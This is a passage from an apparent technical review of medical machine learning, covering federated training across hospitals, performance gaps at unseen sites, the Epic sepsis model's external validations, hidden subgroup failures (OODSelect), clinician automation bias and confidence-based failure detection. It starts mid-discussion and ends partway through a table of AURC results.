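Suppose the hospitals have 8,000, 1,500 and 500 cases, and one parameter starts the round at 0.50. Training raises it to 0.60 at the largest hospital and lowers it to 0.20 at each of the other two. The new shared value is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.52. The parameter has risen even though training lowered it at two of the three hospitals.

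Pooled training also weights each hospital by its share of the cases. If every hospital took a single step using all its cases before each round of averaging, federated averaging (FedAvg) would make the same changes to the model as pooled training. In practice, hospitals take many steps between rounds to reduce communication, and their models diverge. The average of several good models can be worse than any of them. *FL-MedSegBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared federated methods for outlining structures in medical images. On one participant's retinal photographs, FedAvg had a Dice score of 70.4%, while a model trained on that participant's images alone had 77.0%.

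Hospitals still have good reason to federate, because a model trained at one hospital often does badly at another. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* covers two University of Florida hospitals, in Gainesville and Jacksonville. For predicting a long stay in intensive care, the Gainesville model had an AUC of 0.90 in Gainesville and 0.82 in Jacksonville, while the Jacksonville model had 0.89 in Jacksonville and 0.79 in Gainesville. A single model trained with SCAFFOLD, a variant of federated averaging that corrects for drift, reached 0.90 in Gainesville and 0.87 in Jacksonville. Pooled training reached 0.89 at both. *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular* (2026) found a similar order on dental X-rays. Pooled training did best, federated training came second, and the local models failed at other sites.

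### New patients and new hospitals

Both Florida hospitals had contributed to the federated model, so its AUCs of 0.90 and 0.87 describe new patients at familiar hospitals. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (2021) separates this from the performance at hospitals that never took part. Let R_train be the model's error rate on its training cases, R_in its error rate on new patients at participating hospitals, and R_out its error rate at hospitals outside the federation. Then

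R_out − R_train = (R_in − R_train) + (R_out − R_in)

The first bracket is the out-of-sample gap and the second is the participation gap. If the three error rates are 8%, 11% and 19%, the out-of-sample gap is 3 points and the participation gap is 8. The 2021 paper found sizeable participation gaps in six federated datasets. It also found that data split artificially among participants behaved differently from data that originally came from separate sources. Theoretical work such as *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the same two gaps.

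The usual test of a federated model measures only the out-of-sample gap. Each hospital tests the shared model on patients it held back from training, and the researchers report each hospital's score or the average. *FedMann*, a feasibility study in multiple myeloma, tested its federated model this way. Its external validation tested each site's own model on the other site's patients, which shows how well local models work at another site but not how well the federated model would work at a third hospital. Measuring that would take a leave-one-site-out test, which repeats the whole federated training for each site left out. In *FedUDG*, Ren, Gan and Yu (2026) make the same criticism of research on methods for handling differences between participants, which generally tests those methods on the kinds of data seen in training.

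### More sites in FL-Net

Does a larger federation close the participation gap? Süwer, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net*, published results in September 2026 that bear on this. FL-Net is a software platform for federated research. To test it, they trained a small neural network to predict which patients with diabetes would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, using between 3 and 50 sites. The paper's supplement gives these AUCs:

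| Sites | Local models, participants | Federated, participants | Federated, unseen sites | Pooled, unseen sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.588 | 0.629 | 0.538 | 0.659 |
| 5 | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.543 | 0.663 |
| 10 | 0.575 | 0.623 | 0.543 | 0.654 |
| 25 | 0.542 | 0.615 | 0.549 | 0.651 |
| 33 | 0.535 | 0.617 | 0.550 | 0.656 |
| 40 | 0.541 | 0.624 | 0.562 | 0.656 |
| 50 | 0.542 | 0.635 | 0.554 | 0.654 |

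The federated model's advantage over local training grew from 0.041 with three sites to 0.093 with 50, mainly because the local models at the added sites were worse. The federated model itself hardly improved. At unseen sites, its AUC stayed close to chance and about 0.1 below that of pooled training.

The main text of the same paper gives quite different figures for unseen sites. The AUC ranges from about 0.53 to 0.60 for the federated model and from 0.54 to 0.62 for the pooled model. The federated model is ahead with 5, 10, 25 and 33 training sites, scoring 0.603 against 0.555 with ten. Süwer and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They describe the unseen group in three ways (26 clinics, the last 30, and numbers 120 to 130), so the two sets of figures may come from different test data. The study therefore leaves unclear whether federated training is less accurate than pooling. In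 both sets of figures, though, the federated model did worse at unseen sites than at participating ones.

The researchers created these sites by cutting one dataset, collected from 130 American hospitals, into 130 equal slices in row order, so none of the sites was a real hospital. A gap between slices is weak evidence of what happens when the scanner or the labelling changes.

The federated model's probabilities were also poor. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. With three sites, the local models scored 0.159 and the federated model scored 0.264, which is worse than the 0.25 that would come from giving every patient a 50% risk.

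### Five unseen datasets in FL-MedSegBench

Zhu and colleagues kept the participants fixed and changed the training method. Their benchmark, from March 2026, covers nine tasks, and for four of them they also tested the shared models on datasets that had played no part in training. They conclude that methods which do well on participants also tend to do well outside. The table shows Dice scores in percent for FedAvg and for FedLWS, which adjusts the size of each layer's parameters when averaging. The last column is the rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, between seven methods' average results on participants and their results on the unseen dataset:

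| Unseen dataset | FedAvg, participants | FedAvg, unseen | FedLWS, participants | FedLWS, unseen | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal vessels (ARIA) | 73.0 | 63.4 | 75.3 | 66.4 | 0.89 |
| Retinal vessels (IOSTAR) | 73.0 | 64.0 | 75.3 | 72.4 | 0.89 |
| Prostate | 84.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 0.25 |
| Bowel polyps | 74.4 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 20.7 | 0.75 |
| Breast tumours | 80.6 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 74.2 | −0.04 |

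The claim holds well for retinal vessels, but there is no relationship for breast tumours. However, the seven methods scored within about one point of each other on the unseen breast tumour images, so their order there is mostly chance.

The polyp result is more worrying for anyone who chooses a method by its scores on participants. FedLWS had the lowest participant average of the seven methods, which Zhu and colleagues count as support for their claim. But FedProx averaged 73.8, only 0.2 points higher, and scored 73.0 on the unseen images, where FedLWS scored 20.7. No one could have predicted that 52-point gap from the averages. FedRDN, which had the best participant average for polyps, has no published result on the unseen datasets.

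A high correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy a method will lose on unseen images. FedAvg scored 9 to 10 points lower on the unseen retinal images than on the participants' images, and about 2 points lower on the unseen prostate and polyp images. The unseen images may have been harder or easier than the participants' images, and the benchmark has no pooled model for comparison.

### Federated or pooled training at an unseen hospital

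Models trained by federated learning usually perform better at new sites than models trained at a single site. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) cites an earlier study that found this using more than 610,000 chest X-rays from five datasets on three continents. Results are less consistent when federated training is compared with pooled training.

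*Federated Learning for Cross-Modality Medical Image Segmentation via Augmentation-Driven Generalization* (2026) tested models that outline parts of the heart. At an unseen CT centre, the federated model's Dice score was 92.4% of the pooled model's. At an unseen MRI centre, the two models scored almost the same, at 0.796 and 0.794. Both had been trained on images with artificially altered appearance. Without these alterations, the pooled model scored 0.711 at the MRI centre, so the alterations mattered far more there than the choice between pooling and federating.

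In *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*, two federated models did better than the pooled model at health facilities outside the federation. The researchers suspect that noise from averaging stops the models from fitting the participating facilities too closely.

A difference in prevalence can distort the risk estimates of pooled and federated models alike. *Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury* describes a test at a neuroscience hospital outside the federation, where 5.7% of older patients had delirium after surgery, compared with 13.8% in the development data. Both models overestimated the risk in much the same way.

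### What federation hides

A network can learn to recognise the hospital an image came from even when each hospital keeps its own data. Local training raises the predicted probability of pneumonia for images that look like the hospital's own if pneumonia is common there, and lowers it if pneumonia is rare. After averaging, the shared network can make both adjustments.

Zech and colleagues could compare the hospitals' images and prevalences directly, but in a federation no one can view two hospitals' images side by side, so the shortcut is harder to find. Staff at one hospital may see nothing odd about a marker that appears on all their X-rays. If two hospitals hold copies of the same scan, one copy may be used for training and the other for testing without anyone knowing.

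Privacy rules can hide a simple warning sign, a large difference between sites in how common a condition is. Before training with FL-Net, a researcher can ask each site how many of its patients meet some condition. By default, a site reports any count below 100 as zero and rounds larger counts up. Three test sites with almost 780 patients each had 87, 95 and 86 patients who were readmitted within 30 days, and all three reported zero. They would also have reported zero if the true counts had been 90, 30 and 5. Sites can choose a lower threshold, but that reveals more about small groups of patients.

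The checks can also miss differences in labelling. FL-Net converts every site's records to a shared format and rejects invalid values. In one of its test datasets, from a single large hospital, the researchers marked a patient as not readmitted if the records showed no later admission. A patient who was later admitted to a different hospital would get the same label. The label's format is valid, so only someone who knew how each hospital recorded readmissions would realise that it might mean something else elsewhere.

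### Personalised models have no version for a newcomer

One way to handle differences between participants is to give each a slightly different model. FedBN, for instance, shares most of the network but leaves each hospital its own normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values to suit that hospital's images. This often helped in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark. On tissue slides from three scanners, FedBN averaged 74.4 and FedAvg 66.8.

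A hospital that joins later has no normalisation layers of its own. It could borrow another hospital's, use an average, or train new ones on its own labelled cases, but the participants' scores would not apply to the resulting model. On the unseen datasets, Zhu and colleagues tested only the methods that produce one shared model, so their study gives no evidence on whether FedBN's advantage extends to new hospitals.

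In *Prompt Estimation from Prototypes for Federated Prompt Tuning of Vision Transformers*, Yashwanth, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note that personalised methods tend to do worse for new participants. Their alternative keeps all trained parameters shared and adapts the model to each image by mixing small learned inputs, one for each class, based partly on how common each class is at the site. A new hospital could use the shared parameters immediately, but it would need to know its own class prevalence to form the mixture. They tested the method on everyday images, not medical ones.

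### Federated domain generalization

Federated domain generalization aims to train models that work at sites outside the federation. Ren and colleagues sort its methods into four families, by whether they align features across participants, alter or generate training images, change the local training objective, or change how the server combines the models.

Alignment is awkward without shared data. In a federation, each hospital's copy of DANN's site classifier sees only that hospital's images, so it can give the same answer every time and teaches the network nothing. Safari Loaliyan, Ambite and colleagues (2025), in *FedDAPL*, added a penalty that keeps each local classifier close to the average of all of them. They trained on 1,587 brain scans from 15 sites, grouped into five participants, one of which held about 60% of the scans. The task was to predict a person's age, and the test used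 594 scans from 19 unseen sites:

| Training method | Average error at unseen sites (years) |
|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 6.25 |
| Federated DANN without the penalty | 7.28 |
| FedDAPL | 5.62 |
| Ordinary pooled training | 5.70 |
| Pooled DANN | 5.12 |

FedDAPL's error was 10% lower than that of federated averaging and level with that of ordinary pooled training. The paper's text gives the reduction as 22%, but that figure matches the comparison with the unpenalised DANN. Even 10% is probably too high, because Safari Loaliyan and colleagues chose the penalty strength based on error on the unseen sites. The other two strengths they list gave errors of 5.88 and 5.89, about 6% lower than federated averaging. With a different optimiser, which they had not tuned, FedDAPL's error was 6.32, no better than federated averaging.

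FedUDG, which Ren and colleagues introduced in November 2026, selects the version of its model that does best on held-out cases from the labelled participants, rather than on cases from the test site. It also lets participants without labels contribute, by training on predictions that several versions of the model agree on. FedUDG had the highest average accuracy on unseen participants in 12 of 13 settings, all with non-medical images such as photographs and drawings.

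## Why the failure goes unnoticed in use

Neither special training methods nor a larger federation guarantees accuracy at a new hospital, so the model's users there may have to detect a failure themselves, and they rarely have the information to do so.

### Answers that come late or never

To count a model's mistakes, a hospital needs the correct answers, which often arrive long after the predictions. A cancer that a screening model misses may not be found until the next screening. Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, can develop within hours, but doctors are often unsure whether a patient has it until afterwards, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Even then, the diagnosis depends on which definition of sepsis is used. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*,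 Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. One definition gave 5,832 cases and another gave 2,366.

Staff rarely recheck the cases a model clears, so they never learn the correct answer for some of them. Suppose the fourth hospital in the invented pneumonia example checks only the 175 X-rays in every 1,000 that its model flags. Staff find 60 pneumonias and 115 false alarms, so 34% of the alarms are correct, compared with 49% at the training hospitals. They could easily attribute the difference to having fewer patients with pneumonia. The 40 missed pneumonias are among the 825 X-rays that nobody checks, so the model appears from the hospital's records to have found every case. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because a case gets a correct answer only if someone decides to check it. Rereading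 100 randomly chosen cleared X-rays would turn up about five missed pneumonias, compared with about two at a training hospital.

Selective labels can also distort a formal evaluation. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both missed a case, it counted as a correct negative. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which would help the patient meet the definition and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues doubt that this effect was large, because recorded sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals switched to the updated model. However, an older model had already been sending alerts there, so the earlier rates may contain the same distortion.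 Dutta and colleagues avoided this effect by hiding the model's scores from clinicians.

### One case at a time

Even a radiologist who recognised every mistake would struggle to notice that the model's error rate had risen. In 100 X-rays, the model would make about 16 mistakes at the fourth hospital, compared with about 10 at a training hospital, and chance alone commonly moves such a count by three in either direction. Real users recognise only some of the mistakes, and they have little reason to recheck an answer the model gives with high confidence.

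False alarms are easier to notice than missed cases because nurses can complain about an alert that keeps going off, while a missed case produces no alert. Wong, Cao and colleagues studied nurses' reports of too many sepsis alerts alongside the number of alerts in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021).

No one routinely combined different hospitals' experience with the sepsis tool sold by Epic Systems. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* found no formal system for monitoring the tool across sites and no central reporting of harm.

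### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Epic sells the health-record software used by more than half of American hospitals. Its original sepsis model is a form of logistic regression that gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters pooled from three health-care organisations. Hundreds of hospitals installed it, including those of Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, which had supplied none of the data.

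In 2021, Michigan researchers published a test on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. They used a definition close to those of two federal health agencies and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the model would have:

- raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total
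- missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%)
- caught 843 cases, so that 12% of the alerts were correct
- caught 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts

The Michigan researchers changed the definition of sepsis, so the drop in AUC can't be attributed to the new hospital alone. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that billing codes were too imprecise to define sepsis. He told Stat News that a model trained this way partly learns to predict what doctors are already doing (quoted in Tech Brew, 2021).

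Timing turned out to matter a great deal. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the same model on 77,582 Michigan stays, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and changed only which scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
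| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before any sign of treatment appeared, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids or certain blood tests, patients with an alert were no more likely to have sepsis than the average patient. The early scores were also based on less information, which may account for part of the drop in performance. But a hospital that tracked the model's AUC over whole stays would have seen 0.87 and had no reason to suspect a problem.

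Other hospitals' results varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65 from three external studies. Almost all of the variation between their results was due to real differences rather than chance. A nine-hospital study described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

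### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the set-up hypothetical and said the threshold was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses, though it would suit a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients. Epic also said that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it, and that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

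The objection about the threshold is weak because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and a higher one would have missed more than 67% of cases. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. Michigan used 6 for its inpatients, and many other institutions used 5 or 6, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The point about tuning is stronger, but it means a hospital can't rely on the developer's figures without doing its own checks. Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly install such tools without these checks.

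Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses a different algorithm (gradient-boosted trees) and a newer definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. For each, they found the score at which alerts would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Alerts that were correct |
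|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The revision was a clear improvement on the original model, whose AUC at these health systems ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The revised model still had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians appeared to recognise sepsis. But staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. The suitable threshold also varied so much that a hospital could not safely use another's. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases.

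All four health systems had first tuned the model on their own patients, so the study does not show how it performs untuned at an unseen site. Neither does the study by Dutta and colleagues, who trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters. In their study, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. At one threshold it detected 82% of cases under the definition used in training, but only 11% of alerts were correct. As of August 2025, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the original model.

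### Accuracy-on-the-line

A hospital that does check its model may look only at the average, which can hide a group of patients for whom the model does badly. A well-known finding has made averages look more trustworthy than they are. When researchers test many models on familiar data and on data from a new source, the models that do better on the first usually do better on the second as well. This is called accuracy-on-the-line, because the results fall close to a line when plotted on a suitable scale:

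Φ⁻¹(internal accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(external accuracy)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy to a scale on which 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If a is positive, models that are more accurate at home are also more accurate at the new source, but they can still lose a lot of accuracy there. If a is 2, a model that is 98% accurate at home drops to 84% at the new source, and one that is 84% accurate drops to 69%.

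Many researchers took this pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. A shortcut raises internal accuracy and lowers external accuracy, so if models differed mainly in how much they relied on shortcuts, the line would slope downwards. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that it often does slope downwards for a large group of cases, and that the remaining cases hide this. An invented example with 1,000 X-rays from a new hospital shows how:

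| Model | Internal accuracy | Correct in group 1 (770 X-rays) | Correct in group 2 (230 X-rays) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 620 | 90 | 710 |
| B | 85% | 605 | 140 | 745 |
| C | 90% | 590 | 190 | 780 |

Model C performs best of the three at the hospitals it was trained on and best overall at the new hospital, but it performs worst for 77% of the new hospital's patients.

### How OODSelect finds the hidden group

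Salaudeen and colleagues call their method OODSelect. OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data from a source that was not in training. The method works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same training sources, varying the type of network, the pretraining and the settings.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out cases from those sources.
3. Record which cases from the new source each model classifies correctly.
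4. Choose how many of the new cases to select, S, and give every case a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights to minimise

 correlation(internal accuracy, accuracy on the weighted cases) + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

5. Measure the correlation on the selected cases again, using models that played no part in choosing them.

The second term in step 4 keeps the selection close to the chosen size. Researchers can then repeat the search to find the largest group in which the correlation is clearly negative.

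Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four pooled chest X-ray datasets to decide whether an image showed any abnormality. They tested the models on 71,433 images from a fifth dataset, MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single institution. The correlation between internal and external accuracy was 0.86 across all the images but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000 (77%). The paper's detailed results give −0.46 for a subset of that size. Both figures are negative, and with 50,000 images the correlation was −0.83.

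They also applied the method to Camelyon17, the lymph-node slides from five hospitals, using 944 models trained on three of the hospitals. At the fourth hospital, the correlation was 0.99 over all 129,838 patches and −0.54 on a subset of 35,000 (27%). At the fifth, it was 0.80 over all 146,722 patches and −0.62 on a subset of 60,000 (41%). The result for the fifth hospital is less secure because the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models, was still positive on that subset, at 0.28. For the chest X-rays, the rank correlation reversed along with the ordinary correlation.

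### Whether the selection created the result

The method searches for a negative correlation, so finding one is not surprising. With tens of thousands of images to choose from, a search could pick out images on which the better models failed by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to select the images, 20% to choose between versions of the selection, and the last 20% to produce the reported correlations. The correlation stayed negative in the last group. If the selection had only captured chance failures in the first group, it should have been positive, as it was for random subsets of 55,000 X-rays (0.84). The chest X-ray result was also similar, though different in strength, when the models used for selection and testing came from different network families.

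This is good evidence that the models share a real weakness on these images. However, the researchers held out models rather than images, so the test doesn't show that the next 71,433 X-rays from the same institution would contain an equally large problem group.

Difficulty alone cannot explain why the correlation reverses on the selected images. Salaudeen and colleagues compared them with the images that the most models got wrong. In small subsets of these hardest images, the correlation was usually near zero, but that comparison is weaker than it looks, because if almost every model fails on every image, the models' accuracies hardly differ. Larger subsets are more informative. For the 7,500 hardest X-rays, the correlation was −0.44, compared with −0.98 for the 7,500 that OODSelect chose. For the 55,000 hardest, it was 0.84, the same as for a random subset.

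A difference in labelling might explain part of the negative correlation. Suppose the new institution counts a faint shadow as an abnormality and the training sources do not. The models that learned the training standard best would then be marked wrong most often on images with faint shadows, and the correlation could turn negative even if no model used a shortcut. The comparison with hard images accounts for random labelling errors but does not rule out a consistent difference in labelling. In the conference version of their abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that accuracy-on-the-line "can be" an artefact of averaging, which is a fair summary of the evidence. In another version, they write that it "often" is.

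A negative correlation also does not show that any particular model is inaccurate. In the invented example, model C still classifies 77% of group 1 correctly, only four points fewer than model A. On the Camelyon17 subsets, every model did better than chance. MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. That could happen, but a correlation of −0.46 or −0.60 allows many exceptions, so it doesn't show that the top model actually came last.

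A hospital couldn't use OODSelect to monitor a newly installed model, because the method needs correct answers and hundreds of other models. Looking for unusual images wouldn't replace it, because when Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images that differed most from the training data, according to a general-purpose image network, the correlation was often still positive. The chest X-ray subset differed from the full dataset in patients' sex and race, and in the frequency of certain pleural (lung-lining) conditions, but many datasets don't record such details.

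### Whether clinicians catch the errors

A doctor who reviews every prediction could in principle correct the model's mistakes. Experiments on reliance test this by deliberately showing clinicians wrong predictions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists gave these shares of correct ratings:

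| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how clinicians' diagnoses change when a model relies on something closer to a shortcut. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised that accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from a model deliberately biased, for example to favour pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older,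 lowered it by 11.3 points.

Some of the clinicians also saw highlighted areas of the X-ray meant to explain each prediction. With the biased model, these highlights could have revealed that it was relying on something irrelevant. These clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 11.3 points without the highlights, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Both experiments used staged predictions with far more errors than a hospital would expect from a working product, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Clinicians might be more careful with real patients, or less careful after months of mostly correct predictions, which would give them more reason to trust the model than ten correct suggestions did.

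## Confidence scores as a warning for single cases

Radiologists who can't recheck every prediction could use confidence scores to find the ones most likely to be wrong without knowing the correct answers. At hospitals the model wasn't trained on, these scores detect errors better than chance, but many wrong predictions still get high confidence.

### How to compute a confidence score

The simplest score comes from the network's ordinary output. A classifier produces one number, z, for each possible answer, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

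probability of answer j = exp(zⱼ) / (sum of exp(z) over all the answers)

If the outputs are 1.2 for pneumonia and −1.0 for no pneumonia, the probabilities are 90% and 10%. The confidence score is the larger of the two, 90%, which researchers call the maximum softmax probability.

Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network several times, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and averages the results. If three runs give pneumonia probabilities of 95%, 60% and 85%, the score is 80%. An ensemble averages the results of several separately trained networks instead.

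Other scores are learned. ConfidNet, for example, is a second network that estimates the probability the first network gives to the correct answer. It learns this from training cases, where the correct answer is known.

A fourth approach uses the network's internal features to measure distance from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from the centre of the nearest class, allowing for how widely that class spreads in each direction. TrustScore divides the distance to the nearest training case of any other class by the distance to the nearest case of the predicted class. If the nearest healthy X-ray is 6 units away and the nearest pneumonia X-ray is 2, a prediction of pneumonia scores 3. Distances of 60 and 20 would also give 3, so TrustScore can be high for an image unlike anything in training.

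### Referral and the risk-coverage curve

Whatever the score, the hospital sets a threshold. The software reports predictions that reach it and refers the other cases to a human. The share of cases it keeps is the coverage, and the error rate among them is the risk. Here are ten invented X-rays, sorted by confidence, with the coverage and risk if the software keeps that case and all those above it:

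| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 98% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 97% | Wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 95% | Right | 40% | 25% |
| 91% | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 88% | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 80% | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 74% | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 66% | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 58% | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

With a threshold of 70%, the software refers two X-rays to a radiologist, including one of the three mistakes, and the risk falls from 30% to 25%. To refer the mistake with 97% confidence as well, the hospital would need a threshold above 97%, and the radiologist would have to read eight of the ten X-rays.

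Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it (AURC) is roughly the average of the last column, which is 18.7% here. If the three mistakes had the three lowest scores, the AURC would be 6.5%. Random scores would give 30% on average.

A model can also lower its AURC by making fewer mistakes, even if its confidence scores are no better at finding them. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) recommend the measure in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* because fewer mistakes and better confidence scores both reduce silent failures. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) prefer to measure only how well the scores separate correct predictions from wrong ones. They use the AUC for error detection, which is the probability that a random correct prediction has a higher score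 than a random wrong one. For the ten X-rays, the correct prediction has the higher score in 15 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.71.

### Why good calibration is not enough

Suppose the model had given all ten X-rays a confidence of 70%, and seven of its predictions were right. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would not help decide which X-rays to recheck.

Bernhardt and colleagues simulated the opposite problem. Two models made identical predictions, but the first had well-calibrated confidence scores and the second had scores squeezed into the range from 90% to 100%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. Both had an AUC of 0.82 for error detection, because squeezing the scores did not change their order.

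Rabanser and Papernot (2025) conclude in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that recalibration can't improve the choice of cases to refer at a given coverage if it preserves the order of the scores. Temperature scaling, a common method that divides the network's outputs by a constant, preserves the order when there are two possible answers and can change it slightly when there are more. An ensemble can change the order more, and in their tests on everyday images ensembles came closest to a perfect ordering.

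### Chest X-rays and skin lesions from new sites

The closest historical test of these scores on pooled medical data is the 2023 study by Bungert and colleagues. They pooled three public chest X-ray collections, held out either the NIH or the Stanford collection as the new site, and averaged the two results. They also pooled photographs of skin lesions, holding out one of two clinics or certain types of lesion. The table gives the AURC in percent:

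| Score | X-rays, familiar sites | X-rays, new site | Skin, familiar sites | Skin, new clinic | Skin, new lesion types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 15.3 | 23.1 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 49.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 14.9 | 22.1 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 49.3 |
| ConfidNet | 15.1 | 22.8 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 51.1 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 14.7 | 23.5 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 45.5 |

With softmax confidence scores, the AURC rose by about half at a new site for both X-rays and skin lesions. It stayed below 1% for skin lesions, where unfamiliar types of lesion raised it far more than an unfamiliar clinic did. The AURC doesn't show how much of the rise came from extra mistakes and how much from confidence scores that were worse at flagging them.

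No published method reliably beat softmax across the four kinds of image in the study. Monte Carlo dropout came closest, but its advantage on X-rays was small, and it was slightly worse than softmax on artificially degraded microscope images. On X-rays, it helped when the researchers brightened the images but hurt when they darkened them.

DeVries and Taylor's method, a learned score designed to detect unfamiliar images, did better than every other score when the new clinic was Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, but did poorly when it was Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. A developer who tested the scores at only one unseen clinic could therefore choose one that does poorly at the next.

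### Two benchmarks from 2022

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, and none consistently beat softmax. They focused mainly on new cases from familiar sources, although the test images in one set of colon slides came from a different clinical centre. The AUC for error detection was above 0.75 on every dataset. But on most of them, even with a threshold that referred 20% of the correct predictions, the scores missed a large share of the errors.

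Jaeger and colleagues included the Camelyon17 lymph-node slides, with one hospital left out of training. They used an ordinary convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer type of network, which they had pretrained on everyday photographs. The AURCs, in percent, were:

| Network | Score | Familiar hospitals | Unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Softmax | 1.0 | 14.3 |
| Convolutional | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.7 | 15.1 |
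| Convolutional | ConfidNet | 0.5 | 13.2 |
| Transformer | Softmax | 0.01 | 6.3 |
| Transformer | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.01 | 30.4 |
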